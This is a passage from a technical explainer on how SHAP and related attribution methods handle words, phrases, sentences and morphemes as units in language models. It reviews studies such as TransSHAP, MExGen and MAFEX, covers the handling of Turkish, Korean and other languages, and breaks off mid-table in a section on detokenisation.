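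When words are the players, spaces rather than the tokeniser determine how the text is divided, and this can affect the scores in a similar way. Suppose a model returns 1 if a review contains either "great" or the phrase "top notch", and 0 otherwise. With words as players, "top" and "notch" get 1/6 each and "great" gets 2/3, the same scores that "fant", "astic" and "great" had as tokens. To give the two expressions equal credit, someone would have to decide to treat "top notch" as a single player.

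## Making the word the unit from the start

A program that splits the text into words before SHAP runs needs no aggregation rules. SHAP then hides or shows whole words, and the model's tokeniser splits each resulting text into tokens. The model still receives "disappointing" as three tokens, but always all three together. The word gets a single Shapley value, which depends only on the model's output for texts where each word is either complete or hidden.

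### TransSHAP

Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues (2021), in *BERT meets Shapley*, describe an early version of this approach called TransSHAP. It uses Kernel SHAP, a general SHAP algorithm that runs a model on many altered inputs and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs, with one coefficient per feature. Kernel SHAP expects a row of numbers, as in a table of medical records, so TransSHAP converts words to numbers and back again:

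1. A splitter made for tweets divides the text into words, emojis and some punctuation marks.
2. TransSHAP gives each distinct piece a number, which turns the tweet into a row of numbers.
3. Kernel SHAP changes some of the numbers in the row, and repeats this to produce many altered rows.
4. TransSHAP turns each altered row back into words.
5. BERT's tokeniser splits those words into tokens, and the model returns a probability for each class.
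6. Kernel SHAP fits its linear model to the probabilities, which gives one score per word.

Because the tokeniser runs only in step 5, no altered text contains half a word. TransSHAP fills the changed positions with randomly drawn words, so a score compares a word with random other words, whereas SHAP's text masker compares it with a placeholder. Kokalj and colleagues acknowledge that random replacement can make sentences ungrammatical or meaningless, and they planned to draw replacements that fit the context.

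They demonstrated the method on a model that classifies tweets as positive, negative or neutral with 66.6% accuracy. They also asked 38 people, mostly researchers and PhD students, to compare its charts with those of SHAP and LIME, an older method that also fits a linear model to altered inputs. TransSHAP's layout, which shows the words in sentence order, scored 3.66 out of 5, against 3.13 for LIME and 2.42 for SHAP. In the overall ranking, however, 54.3% chose LIME and 40.0% chose TransSHAP. The survey compared ways of drawing the scores, so it doesn't show whether word scores are better than fragment scores.

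### A masker that splits at spaces

Users of the SHAP library no longer have to convert the text to numbers first. They can give the text masker a function that returns the pieces of a text with their start and end positions, as SHAP's "humiliated" notebook does. The notebook also shows a shorter option, which is to pass the masker the pattern `\W`, which matches any character that isn't a letter, digit or underscore.

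Another sentence in the notebook begins "i can go from feeling so hopeless to so damned hopeful". For sadness, "hopeless" scores 8.14 and "hopeful" scores −1.98. The word "so" scores −0.33 the first time and −0.08 the second, because each occurrence is a separate player.

Using words as players also reduces the number of model runs. Each player removed halves the number of coalitions that exact Shapley values require, and merging a word's $k$ fragments into one player removes $k-1$ players. The reduction is smaller for PartitionExplainer, because its runs grow with the square of the number of players. If a text averages 1.3 tokens per word, a balanced tree over words needs about 40% fewer runs than one over tokens. The splitting function also adds no special tokens at the start and end of the text, so it avoids the runs they wasted in the film sentence.

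If SHAP still stops early, "not" and "disappointing" get equal shares of any credit left on their group, however the tokeniser splits them.

The notebook's function works well on its own examples, which have no punctuation, but it needs changes for ordinary text. It starts a new piece at every separator, so in "great, but" the comma ends the piece "great" and the space after it ends an empty piece, which SHAP would treat as a player. A full stop at the end of the text falls outside all the positions the function returns. A user should therefore check that the masker reproduces the original text when nothing is hidden.

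If each word's position starts at its first letter, hiding one word can change how GPT-2's tokeniser encodes the next, as explained earlier. Starting each position at the space before the word should prevent this.

The masker's `mask_token` option, listed in SHAP's documentation, lets the user supply BERT's mask token instead of the three dots that SHAP otherwise uses with this function. A hidden word then leaves one placeholder, however many tokens it had, so the number of placeholders is no longer a clue to the word's length.

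### Phrases and sentences as players

The formula allows players to be larger than words. GrammarSHAP, by Mosca and colleagues, scores phrases at several levels. A grammatical parser divides each sentence into nested phrases, and the program works upwards from single words until the whole sentence is one unit. At each level, an adapted Kernel SHAP hides or shows each group as a whole. The parser accepts only complete words, so the program has to match them to BERT's tokens.

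Mosca and colleagues timed three ways of scoring phrases on a laptop, using 20 film reviews and review sentences.

| Method | Average time |
|---|---|
| PartitionExplainer | 2 seconds |
| Kernel SHAP on single tokens, with scores summed by phrase | 3,554 seconds |
| GrammarSHAP | 183 seconds |

GrammarSHAP was 19 times faster than summing, but this is weak evidence that larger units save time. The switch from background texts to mask tokens, described earlier, made it 60 times faster by itself. Scoring every level of the parse takes extra runs, which may have cancelled part of that gain.

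Mosca and colleagues judged the explanations by eye. In mixed reviews, GrammarSHAP showed both praise and criticism, while the summed scores showed only the side that agreed with the model's prediction. PartitionExplainer's groups were too coarse. Mask tokens may also explain part of the difference, since they list one-sided scores among the problems they had before switching to mask tokens.

*More Than Words* tested larger units more systematically by comparing tokens with whole sentences. It used BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each, so the results are about older classifiers. The models classified film reviews by sentiment, medical abstracts by condition, and Wikipedia articles by whether their tone was promotional.

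The first test compared the explanations of two copies of each model, trained from different random starting weights. If two copies make the same predictions, a reliable method should give them similar explanations. The second test compared the explanations of a trained model with those of an untrained one, which should differ. The third compared ten SHAP runs on the same model and text. All three measured the overlap between lists of the top quarter of units by dividing the number of units in both lists by the number in either.

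The table shows the median overlap for sentences minus that for tokens, in percentage points, for BERT.

| Texts | Two trained copies (higher is better) | Trained and untrained (lower is better) | Repeated runs (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | +20 | −17 | +62 |
| Medical abstracts | +15 | −5 | +65 |
| Wikipedia articles | −25 | −23 | +12 |

Across all four models, sentences did better in 8 of 12 cases on the first test, 10 of 12 on the second and 12 of 12 on the third. All four exceptions on the first test were on the Wikipedia articles.

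Some of this advantage comes from having fewer units. In a text of eight sentences, the top quarter is two sentences, and two random pairs have no sentence in common 54% of the time. Two random selections of 50 tokens out of 200 almost always overlap. With BERT on film reviews, the trained and untrained models had no top sentences in common in 49% of cases, against 8% for tokens, but random sentence rankings could have produced a figure like 49%. The first test is more convincing, because the two trained copies of BERT agreed exactly on 53% of the film reviews, and two random pairs out of eight sentences would match exactly only once in 28 times.

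The third result has a similar cause. *More Than Words* allowed SHAP $2M+2{,}048$ coalitions for $M$ players. A text of 11 sentences has only 2,048 coalitions, so SHAP can try them all instead of sampling at random. A text of 100 words has far too many for that, so the gain from replacing tokens with words should be much smaller. The sentence scores that *More Than Words* obtained by summing token scores often varied more between runs than the token scores did, so the stability came from treating sentences as players from the start.

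In the last experiment, crowd workers labeled texts that had no highlights, the most important words highlighted, or the most important sentences highlighted. Both kinds of highlighting covered about 10% of the text.

| Texts | No highlights | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87% correct | 80% | 84% |
| Wikipedia articles | 62% correct | 61% | 65% |

*More Than Words* concludes that people did significantly better with sentences than with words, but its p-values of 0.03 and 0.10 were both above its significance threshold of 0.017. On film reviews, people were most accurate without any highlights.

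### Explaining generated text

SHAP can explain a classifier's numeric output directly, but a chatbot returns text, so explanation methods for generative models must choose how to measure how much an answer changes, as well as the units to hide. Many of them delete hidden units instead of masking them, which leaves no placeholder but can put words next to each other that were separated in the original text.

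*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) lets the user supply a splitter, so the units can be tokens, words or longer strings. It sends the model prompts with some units removed and compares each answer with the answer to the full prompt. It measures similarity by the words the two answers share, giving more weight to rare words. A unit's score is the average similarity for prompts that contain it minus the average for prompts that don't.

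Despite its name, TokenSHAP's formula doesn't give Shapley values. If TokenSHAP tested every combination, each would count equally, and the result would be the Banzhaf value described in the previous section. In practice, it tests every prompt with exactly one unit missing, plus a random sample of others. Without the random sample, it would rank units in the same order as leave-one-out scores.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts. On average, it scored the original words 0.033 higher than the inserted ones. When they asked a language model to rate the words, the gap was 0.019, and with random scores it was 0.017. Random scores should produce no gap on average, so a good part of TokenSHAP's lead may be chance.

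In llmSHAP, Naudot and colleagues let the user choose the units. Their test prompts list a patient's symptoms and ask for the likely disease, and each symptom is one player, however many words or tokens it contains. To measure how much the answer changes, they use a separate language model to convert both answers into vectors, then compare the vectors. This recognises paraphrases better than counting shared words.

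Ten symptoms have 1,024 coalitions, each requiring a call to the language model. To save calls, Naudot and colleagues also tried a sliding window, which hides only symptoms that are close together in the list and keeps all the others visible. With a window of three, ten symptoms need at most 64 calls, but the scores are no longer additive. Suppose an answer requires two words that are too far apart to share a window. Each is always tested with the other visible, so each gets full credit and the total is twice what it should be.

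*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a method that handles long inputs by first scoring sentences, then dividing only the most important ones into phrases or words and scoring again. The language-processing library spaCy finds the boundaries, and users can exclude punctuation and fixed instructions from the scoring.

If the model reveals its probabilities, MExGen measures the average log-probability of the original answer $y$, which has $\ell$ tokens, given a shortened input $x$:

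$$S(x)=\frac1\ell\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x).$$

If the model returns only text, MExGen compares the new answer with the original one, much as llmSHAP does.

To test the scores, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked units until 20% of the tokens were gone and measured how much the output changed. A larger change means the scores had identified the parts that mattered. For a summarising model on short news articles, MExGen with a SHAP-like algorithm scored 13.8 and PartitionExplainer 9.4. For Llama-3-8B answering questions about a passage, the figures were 57.0 and 38.5. PartitionExplainer scored higher in only one of eight comparisons, 33.2 to 32.0.

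With MExGen's units, even leave-one-out scores beat PartitionExplainer in the other seven comparisons. This suggests that MExGen's advantage comes more from its choice of units and its gradual refinement than from the formula for dividing credit. But the methods also differ in how they hide text and allocate model runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using words as units.

### When the output is a split word

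Choosing words as players solves the problem only for the input. A generative model also generates "disappointing" one token at a time, so a user who wants to know why it produced that word needs the probability of the whole word. For GPT-style tokenisers, multiplying the probabilities of the word's tokens is not enough to get this.

These tokenisers mark where a word begins and leave its end unmarked. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, use the example "She saw the mark". After "She saw the", the token "mark" could be the complete word, or it could be the start of "marker" or "marked". Its probability covers all of these. To get the probability of the word alone, they multiply by a correction:

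$$p(w\mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}p(s_i\mid c,s_{<i})\;\cdot\;\frac{b(c,w)}{b(c)}.$$

Here $c$ is the preceding text and $s_1,\dots,s_k$ are the tokens of word $w$. The term $b(c,w)$ is the probability that the token after $w$ begins a new word or the text ends, and $b(c)$ is the same probability just before $w$. The denominator is needed because a preceding "the" might have continued, for instance as "theory".

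Suppose "mark" has a probability of 0.10 as a token, and a new word follows "mark" with probability 0.70 and "the" with probability 0.98. The word "mark" then has a probability of 0.10 × 0.70 / 0.98 ≈ 0.07. The model already calculates these numbers when it processes the sentence, so the correction needs no extra runs. The correction is mostly unnecessary with tokenisers that mark the ends of words.

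Pimentel and Meister found the uncorrected formula in several studies that use word probabilities to predict how long people take to read each word. Correcting it improved the predictions slightly but consistently and did not change the studies' conclusions.

The correction fits easily into a SHAP explanation of the word's log-probability, which is a sum:

$$\log p(w\mid c)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(s_i\mid c,s_{<i})+\log b(c,w)-\log b(c).$$

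Each term is a separate game with the same players, so by linearity a program can explain the terms separately and add or subtract their scores to get exactly the explanation of the whole output word.

*The Unheard Alternative* applies the correction to models that translate speech into text. It hides parts of the recording, rather than words, to find out why a model produced a feminine or a masculine form. In one sentence, the model translated "student" into Italian as "studentessa" (feminine), which its tokeniser splits into "studente" and "ssa". Multiplying the token probabilities gives 0.899 for "studentessa" and 0.908 for the masculine "studente", so the masculine form appears more likely than the one the model produced.

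The two numbers add up to more than 1 because the first token is the same in both words. Once the model had written "studente", it continued with "ssa" about 99% of the time. The correction lowers the probability of the masculine word to 0.004. An explanation based on the uncorrected 0.908 would show which sounds led the model to write "student" in either gender, but almost nothing about why it chose one gender over the other.

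The correction rarely reversed the ranking of the two forms, and *The Unheard Alternative* found fewer than ten such cases. It tested the explanations by deleting the sounds they marked as important and counting how often the translation changed gender. The corrected and uncorrected versions didn't differ significantly on this measure in French, Spanish or Italian. Even so, the correction is worth making, because it takes almost no extra work and the errors it prevents are large when they occur.

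### Small units and a limited number of runs

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, argue that dividing an input too finely can make a reliable explanation impossible. They treat explanation as communication over a noisy channel. The message is the set of units that matter, and every model run on a masked input delivers a limited amount of information about it. If $k$ out of $d$ units matter, identifying them takes

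$$H=\log_2\binom{d}{k}$$

bits. If each run supplies at most $C$ bits, then $T$ runs supply at most $TC$. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that when the task demands more bits per run than $C$, the probability of error approaches 1 as the task and the number of runs grow together. No cleverer algorithm can prevent this.

Suppose 5 words matter in a text of 100 words. Identifying them takes about 26 bits of information. If the tokeniser splits the text into 150 tokens, and the 5 words make up 8 of them, identifying all 8 takes about 42 bits. If each run gives the same amount of information, that would need 1.6 times as many runs.

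SHAP usually has a harder task, since it scores every unit instead of picking out a few. Karakaya and Ercetin show that the number of runs this takes has to grow at least in proportion to the number of units. In a regression like Kernel SHAP's, each model run adds one equation, so 500 runs give enough equations to determine 400 word scores but not 520 token scores.

Their experiments used simulated data and a photograph of an astronaut, with an artificial model that added random noise to the total brightness of the face. With 300 runs, the explanation located the face well when they divided the picture into a few dozen segments, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the number of segments approached 300. They briefly extend the argument to tokenisation and TokenSHAP, but ran no experiment on text.

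The findings for images may not apply to text, for two reasons. Grouping pixels into segments reduced the number of units from about 10,000 to 60, whereas grouping tokens into words might reduce it by a quarter. The limit also depends on noise, and a text classifier normally returns the same output each time for the same input. If that output were a plain sum of separate effects, one run per unit plus one for the empty text would give every score exactly. Karakaya and Ercetin also count interactions between units as noise, so the limit could still matter for text, but nobody has measured it.

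PartitionExplainer partly avoids the problem, because the group totals it has measured by the time it stops are still reliable.

### What counts as a word

The main drawback of using words as players is the loss of detail inside words. "Hopeless" and "hopeful" had scores of opposite sign in the notebook, although both contain "hope". The scores don't show whether "less" and "ful" made the difference. This matters more in languages whose suffixes carry much of the meaning. One remedy would be to extend MExGen's refinement by splitting only the highest-scoring words into fragments, after all the words have been scored.

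Using words as players also requires a definition of "word", and Pimentel and Meister point out that linguists haven't agreed on one. "Mother-in-law" is usually one word by the rules of grammar but several by the rules of sound. The two researchers settle for the common practice in language processing of splitting text at spaces and other separators. Even then, "word's" can be one word or two, and the choice changes which tokens count as the beginning of a word in their correction.

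In software, this decision is often a line of code. The table shows how the notebook's Python function, which uses `\W`, would split some examples.

| Text | Pieces |
|---|---|
| hopeless | `hopeless` |
| don't | `don`, `t` |
| mother-in-law | `mother`, `in`, `law` |
| हिंदी ("Hindi") | `ह`, an empty piece, `द` |
| 我喜欢这部电影 ("I like this film") | the whole sentence |

SHAP can hide the "t" in "don't" and leave "don'" visible, so the problem of half-hidden words returns. The Hindi word splits into pieces because Python doesn't count Hindi vowel signs as letters. The Chinese sentence, by contrast, isn't split at all because it has no spaces. It becomes a single player that receives all the credit, so the explanation doesn't show which part of the sentence the model used.

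For Chinese, Japanese or Thai, a separate program has to divide the text into words first, and different programs can reasonably divide it differently. 北京大学 ("Peking University") is one word if the program treats it as a name, and two if it separates "Beijing" from "university". SHAP would give one score in the first case and two in the second, for the same model and the same text. The scores then depend on the choice of program, much as fragment scores depend on the tokeniser. The correction for output words has the same problem, since Pimentel and Meister assume that fixed rules can divide the written text into words.

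## Languages in which one word carries several meanings

A word can be too large a unit even in a script with spaces. The one-word Turkish sentence "Gelemedim" means "I could not come" and has four morphemes: "gel" (come), "eme" (not be able to), "di" (past tense) and "m" (I). When words are the players, SHAP scores "I", "could", "not" and "come" separately in the English sentence but gives all the credit to the single Turkish word, so the reader learns nothing beyond the model's output.

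Word scores also hide detail in longer texts. A Turkish film review may contain "beğenmedim" ("I did not like it"), which differs from "beğendim" ("I liked it") only in the suffix "me" (not). A user who wants to know whether the model responds to the negation needs a score for "me" rather than for the whole word.

Filipino is another agglutinative language, meaning that it builds words from long chains of affixes. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Bias Attribution in Filipino Language Models*, divide "nakikipagtalik" ("fornicating") into "na", "ki", "ki", "pag" and "talik". They used a model's probabilities, not SHAP, to measure how much each token pushes it towards a stereotyped sentence, then averaged the token scores within each word. They counted a word as contributing to bias if its score was negative, and the topics with the largest proportion of such words were people, objects and relationships.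 Summing the token scores would have given the same proportions, because a sum has the same sign as a mean, but it would also have reduced the five morphemes to one number.

### Tokens that cut across morphemes

Fragment scores could provide the missing detail if tokenisers cut words between morphemes. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) examines how often they do, using WordPiece tokenisers with vocabularies of 2,000 to 128,000 entries, trained on 5, 20 and 80 gigabytes of Turkish text.

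| Word | Morphemes | Vocabulary | Typical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "evlerimizden" ("from our houses") | ev + ler + imiz + den | small | twelve single letters |
| "evlerimizden" | ev + ler + imiz + den | medium | `ev` `##lerimiz` `##den` |
| "okudum" ("I read", past tense) | oku + du + m | medium | `oku` `##dum` |
| "okudum" | oku + du + m | large | `okudum` |
| "evleriniz" ("your houses") | ev + ler + iniz | large | `evlerini` `##z` |

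Tokenizers with small vocabularies split morphemes into pieces, and those with large vocabularies combine several morphemes into one token. In the last row, the split falls inside the suffix for "your".

Altinok also compared the cuts with a dictionary of morpheme boundaries. The table shows averages for vocabularies of 5,000 to 52,000 entries.

| Words | Token ends that are morpheme ends | Morpheme ends that are token ends | Stems that end where a token ends |
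|---|---|---|---|
| Inflected words of all kinds | 62% | 58% | 57% |
| Common nouns | 80% | 68% | 62% |
| Common verbs | 78% | 50% | 18% |

The first two columns count the end of each word, which every tokeniser gets right. Without it, the 58% for inflected words falls to about half. The averages leave out the vocabularies of 2,000, 20,000 and 128,000 entries because most of those runs split every word into single letters. This makes sense for the smallest vocabulary, but the largest averages fewer than 1.2 tokens per word elsewhere in the study, so those runs probably contain an error.

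Altinok's example explanations use LIME and Integrated Gradients, not SHAP. One example sentence contains "kullanmabilen", a malformed version of "kullanılabilen" ("that can be used"). The smallest vocabulary splits the malformed word into `kullan`, `##ma`, `##bil` and `##en`, and LIME spreads the word's importance over all four tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, the tokens are `kullanma` and `##bilen`, and the highlighting is more concentrated. Altinok considers the second explanation cleaner.

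That preference is hard to justify. Two tokens would look sharper than four even if the word's total score were the same. Only the four-token split follows the morphemes, so only it could show which suffix affected the model's output. More importantly, both models scored zero at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, which is no better than guessing, so their highlights are poor evidence of how a model detects a grammatical error.

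One film review contains the Turkish phrase "memnun etmedi" ("did not satisfy"). With a medium-sized vocabulary, "etmedi" gets the highest score of any token. It contains the verb, the negation and the tense, so neither a token score nor a word score can separate their effects.

### How MAFEX turns token scores into morpheme scores

Yagiz and Horasan (2026), in *Beyond the Token*, propose MAFEX (Morpheme-Aligned Faithful Explanations), a method that scores morphemes in Turkish text. It starts with token scores from an existing method, such as Integrated Gradients, and runs a morphological analyser to find the morphemes. PyPI's *MAFEX*, the download page for the software, gives the central formula:

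$$\phi_{\text{morph}}=A\,\phi_{\text{tok}},\qquad A\in\{0,1\}^{K\times T}.$$

The alignment matrix $A$ has one row for each of the $K$ morphemes and one column for each of the $T$ tokens. An entry is 1 if the token belongs to the morpheme and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the token scores by $A$ sums them within each morpheme, just as the summing rule does for words.

Suppose, as an invented case, that a tokeniser splits "Gelemedim" into "gel", "em", "e" and "dim", with scores of 0.10, −0.40, −0.20 and 0.05. For the morphemes "gel", "eme", "di" and "m", in that order, one possible matrix gives

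$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.10\\-0.40\\-0.20\\0.05\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.10\\-0.60\\0.05\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two pieces of "eme" add up to −0.60, which shows that "not be able to" dominates the word. The proof that additivity survives takes one line:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(A\phi_{\text{tok}})_k=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_{kt}\Bigr)\phi_t=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi_t.$$

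The last step requires every column of $A$ to contain exactly one 1, so each token must belong to exactly one morpheme. The token "dim", from Yagiz and Horasan's own example, breaks this condition because it contains both "di" and "m", which their software lists as separate morphemes.

A matrix of zeros and ones cannot divide the score of the token "dim" between its morphemes, "di" and "m". The matrix above gives the whole 0.05 to "di", which makes "m" look irrelevant. Giving it to both morphemes counts it twice and changes the total from −0.45 to −0.40. Entries of one half would preserve the total, but the equal shares would be a guess, like those PartitionExplainer assigns when it stops early. Altinok's figures suggest that tokens containing more than one morpheme are common in Turkish.

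MAFEX then adds a second term:

$$S^{*}=\lambda\,\phi_{\text{morph}}+(1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{causal}},$$

with $\lambda=0.7$ by default. The causal term comes from ablation, which means removing a morpheme and measuring how the output changes. It might separate "di" from "m", but only if the program removes letters rather than whole tokens.

The additivity proof doesn't cover these final scores. In the "charmless" example, the Shapley values were 0 for "charm" and −0.7 for "less", and removing each part from the full word gave −0.6 and −1.3. If both terms use the same scale, the combined scores are −0.18 and −0.88, which add up to −1.06, although the word changes the output by only −0.7.

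### What the MAFEX results support

Yagiz and Horasan tested MAFEX on 20 Turkish examples with four models. Their measure, F1@1, compares only the top-ranked unit with the correct answer.

| Method | Average F1@1 |
|---|---|
| MAFEX | 91.25% |
| Tokens grouped at random | 55% |
| Integrated Gradients on tokens | 13.75% |
| SHAP on tokens | 8.75% |

The MAFEX paper concludes that MAFEX is "the new standard for faithful multilingual interpretability", but the evidence is far too thin to support that. All 20 examples are in Turkish. The four models were tested on the same texts, so the experiment doesn't amount to 80 independent tests. For a single model, 11 correct answers out of 20 (55%) have a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 77%, and 18 out of 20 (90%) have one of about 68% to 99%.

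Random grouping uses no knowledge of Turkish, yet it scores 46 points higher than SHAP on single tokens. That is more than half of the gap between SHAP and MAFEX. The test itself is a likely cause. If the correct answer is a morpheme, a token that covers only part of it may not count as a match, while a larger group is more likely to cover all of it. Much of MAFEX's lead may therefore come from the size of its units.

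The rest of MAFEX's lead doesn't isolate the effect of $A$ either, because MAFEX also has an ablation term that the token methods lack. A fair test would apply $A$ to SHAP scores without ablation. The experiment doesn't include this test, although the software already computes SHAP scores as a baseline.

The PyPI page also lists results for four models, one of which is not in the paper, and mentions a benchmark of 850 examples. MAFEX scores between 0.65 and 0.71, and Integrated Gradients between 0.39 and 0.45. These figures look more like targets than measurements, because the page labels them "expected results" and a random baseline beats Integrated Gradients by exactly 0.08 for all four models.

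### Morphemes as players or as tokens

Users can avoid the alignment matrix by making morphemes the players, which means giving SHAP's text masker the start and end positions that a morphological analyser finds. If the program deletes hidden morphemes instead of masking them, several of the partial texts for "Gelemedim" are ordinary Turkish words.

| Hidden morphemes | Remaining text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
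| none | gelemedim | I could not come |
| "eme" | geldim | I came |
| "di" | gelemem | I can't come |
| "m" | gelemedi | he, she or it could not come |
| all except "gel" | gel | come! |

These inputs are much more natural than "unic" followed by three dots, but they change what a score means. Turkish has no ending for "he", "she" or "it" in the past tense, so deleting "m" changes the subject from "I" to one of these instead of removing it, and the score of "m" partly reflects that change. A mask token would avoid this substitution, but BERT's tokeniser would treat the "dim" in "gel■dim" as the start of a new word.

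Users who also want word scores can compute Owen values, treating each word as a group of morphemes. Research on Korean grammar supports keeping both levels. *Representing and Parsing Korean Constituency Structure at Different Levels of Granularity* (2026) found that a program analyses sentence structure best when it works with morphemes, even if the final result uses space-separated units. It recommends keeping those larger units in the output and linking the morphemes to them.

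How a word is split into morphemes depends on the analyser, much as how Chinese text is split into words depends on the segmentation program. Turkish "evleri" is ev + leri when it means "their house" and ev + ler + i when it means "his houses". Some linguists also divide "eme" into "e" (be able to) and "me" (not), which would give "Gelemedim" five players instead of four.

Another option is to train a model whose tokens follow morphemes, so that the tokens SHAP scores by default are already suitable units. *KLUE* (2021), a set of Korean language tests and models, uses a morphological analyser to split text into morphemes before applying BPE.

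| Korean word | BPE alone | Analyser, then BPE |
|---|---|---|
| 조경현은 ("Cho Kyunghyun" with a topic marker) | `조경` `##현은` | `조경` `##현` `##은` |
| 분야의 ("of the field") | `분야의` | `분야` `##의` |
| 연구자이다 ("is a researcher") | `연구` `##자이` `##다` | `연구자` `##이다` |

BPE alone joins the last syllable of the name to the topic marker, which is the same problem as with "dim". The analyser separates them, although the name is still in two pieces. Altinok trained small Turkish networks on morphemes and found that negation suffixes received high scores in the explanations. This approach can't help with a model already trained on other tokens.

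Translating the text first is easier but less informative. *LegiGPT* (2025), a study of South Korean transport policy that uses SHAP, found that keyword extraction confused "doro" ("road") with the end of "jedoro" ("as a system"), and translated the texts into English to reduce such errors. For a text classifier, SHAP would then explain how the model handles the translation, but would reveal little about how it handles Korean suffixes.

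The meaning of some words doesn't follow from their parts. The German "Löwenzahn" ("dandelion") literally means "lion's tooth", so separate scores for "lion" and "tooth" would be misleading. *Probing BERT for German Compound Semantics* (Miletić, Schmid and Schulte im Walde, 2025) tested how well German BERT's internal vectors predict whether a compound's meaning follows from its parts. The results for 868 compounds were clearly weaker than those from earlier work on English. This is a reason not to assume that a model processes a compound as the sum of its parts, although the study didn't test attribution scores.

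Arabic raises a different difficulty because many of its morphemes aren't continuous. "Kitab" ("book") and "katib" ("writer") share the root k-t-b, with other sounds between the consonants. If a tokeniser cut "kitab" into single letters, $A$ could add up the scores of "k", "t" and "b", because a morpheme's tokens don't have to be adjacent. But a longer token such as "kita" mixes the root with the pattern around it, and $A$ can't divide it, just as it can't divide "dim".

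Word labels in explanation plots can be unreadable in Arabic script even when the scores are correct. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, used text-recognition software to read 200 labels per language from plots in the style of SHAP and LIME. With default settings, the character error rate was between 82% and 98% for Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian, because the plotting software reversed the letters or failed to join them. The underlying scores were valid. The classifiers used whole words as features, so subword splitting did not cause the errors.

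### Comparing explanations between languages

If finer splitting makes explanations worse, explanations should be less faithful in languages whose words tokenisers split more, meaning that they reflect what drives the model's output less accurately. In *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zhao and Aletras (2024) studied this in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi, using five attribution methods but not SHAP.

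Multilingual models share one vocabulary among about 100 languages, so they tend to split words more often than single-language models. XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, splits 26.1% of English words, while the English RoBERTa splits 7.6%. Multilingual BERT splits the Spanish word "desagradable" ("unpleasant") into "desa", "grada" and "ble". The first break comes one letter after the negative prefix "des". Spanish BERT keeps the word whole.

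Explanations were less faithful for XLM-R than for single-language RoBERTa models, but mostly more faithful for multilingual BERT than for single-language BERT models. Zhao and Aletras link this contrast to how the models split words, since XLM-R differs more from its counterparts in tokens per word than multilingual BERT does. The correlations with the two faithfulness measures are −0.86 and −0.91, but they come from only six data points in two clusters, and the three points for multilingual BERT show no clear pattern. XLM-R is also much larger than its counterparts, and the gap in one measure grew from 0.100 to 0.186 when they used an even larger version.

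Their tokeniser swap is more convincing. They gave XLM-R the tokeniser of French RoBERTa and kept the rest of its pretrained network. The table averages their results over the five attribution methods. A score of 1 means the highest-scoring tokens were no better than a random selection.

| Model | Only top tokens kept | Top tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| French RoBERTa | 1.24 | 1.51 |
| English RoBERTa with the French tokeniser | 1.22 | 1.35 |
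| XLM-R with the French tokeniser | 1.19 | 1.37 |
| XLM-R with its own tokeniser | 1.05 | 1.06 |

The swap closed about 70% of the gap between XLM-R and French RoBERTa. It also required new vectors for the French tokens, so splitting wasn't the only change. The tests also keep or remove a fixed percentage of tokens, so the amount of text affected depends on the tokeniser. When Zhao and Aletras instead hid part of every token in proportion to its score, multilingual and single-language models did about equally well. The tokeniser may therefore have affected the test more than the explanations.

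Newer results also suggest that splitting text into more tokens does not always lower explanation scores. In *ICE* (2026), a study of how to evaluate explanations, GPT-2's explanations scored 66% in Hindi, where its tokeniser expands the text 8.1 times, but only 15.8% in French, where the expansion is 1.8. In Turkish, the explanations scored 79.3% for Qwen 2.5-7B and 29.7% for GPT-2. *ICE* concludes that tokenisation is one factor, along with the model, the language, the dataset and the way the test alters the text.

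Differences in accuracy also complicate such comparisons. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on five subjects in several languages. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word, although the relationship was statistically significant in only 24. Languages with little training data also tend to have more tokens per word, so splitting words into more tokens may not be the cause of the lower accuracy. A study that compares explanations in Turkish and English should therefore check that the model performs about equally well in both.

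## How models assemble words internally, and what input scores can claim

When SHAP treats words as players, it hides whole words at a time, but a transformer still starts with one vector per fragment. Each layer updates these vectors, called hidden states, in two steps. Attention brings in information from other positions, then a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. If a model joins "un", "h" and "appiness" into one word, the evidence should be in the hidden states.

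Researchers call this joining detokenisation and have studied it mainly in GPT-style models, where information flows only from left to right. The hidden states at "un" and "h" therefore contain nothing about "appiness". The last fragment is the first position with access to the whole word, so researchers usually look there.

### Reading whole words from hidden states

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested whether Llama-2-7B, a 32-layer model, distinguishes real words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier labelled each hidden state as word or nonword according to its four nearest neighbours. At the last token, its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and peaked at 89% in layer 13. At the second-to-last token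 of longer words, it reached only 61%. The tokens up to that point also often occur together, so familiar token sequences alone don't explain the 89%.

The next experiments tested whether the last fragment's hidden state identifies the particular word. Kaplan and colleagues took words that have their own token, such as "cats", and split them artificially, for example into "ca" and "ts". In each layer, they looked for the vocabulary entry whose vector best matched the hidden state at "ts". They repeated this with typos, which also break words into pieces.

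Words that the tokeniser normally splits have no vocabulary entry to match. For these, the researchers inserted the hidden state into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word, and counted how often it wrote the original word.

| Words | Recovered in the best layers | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
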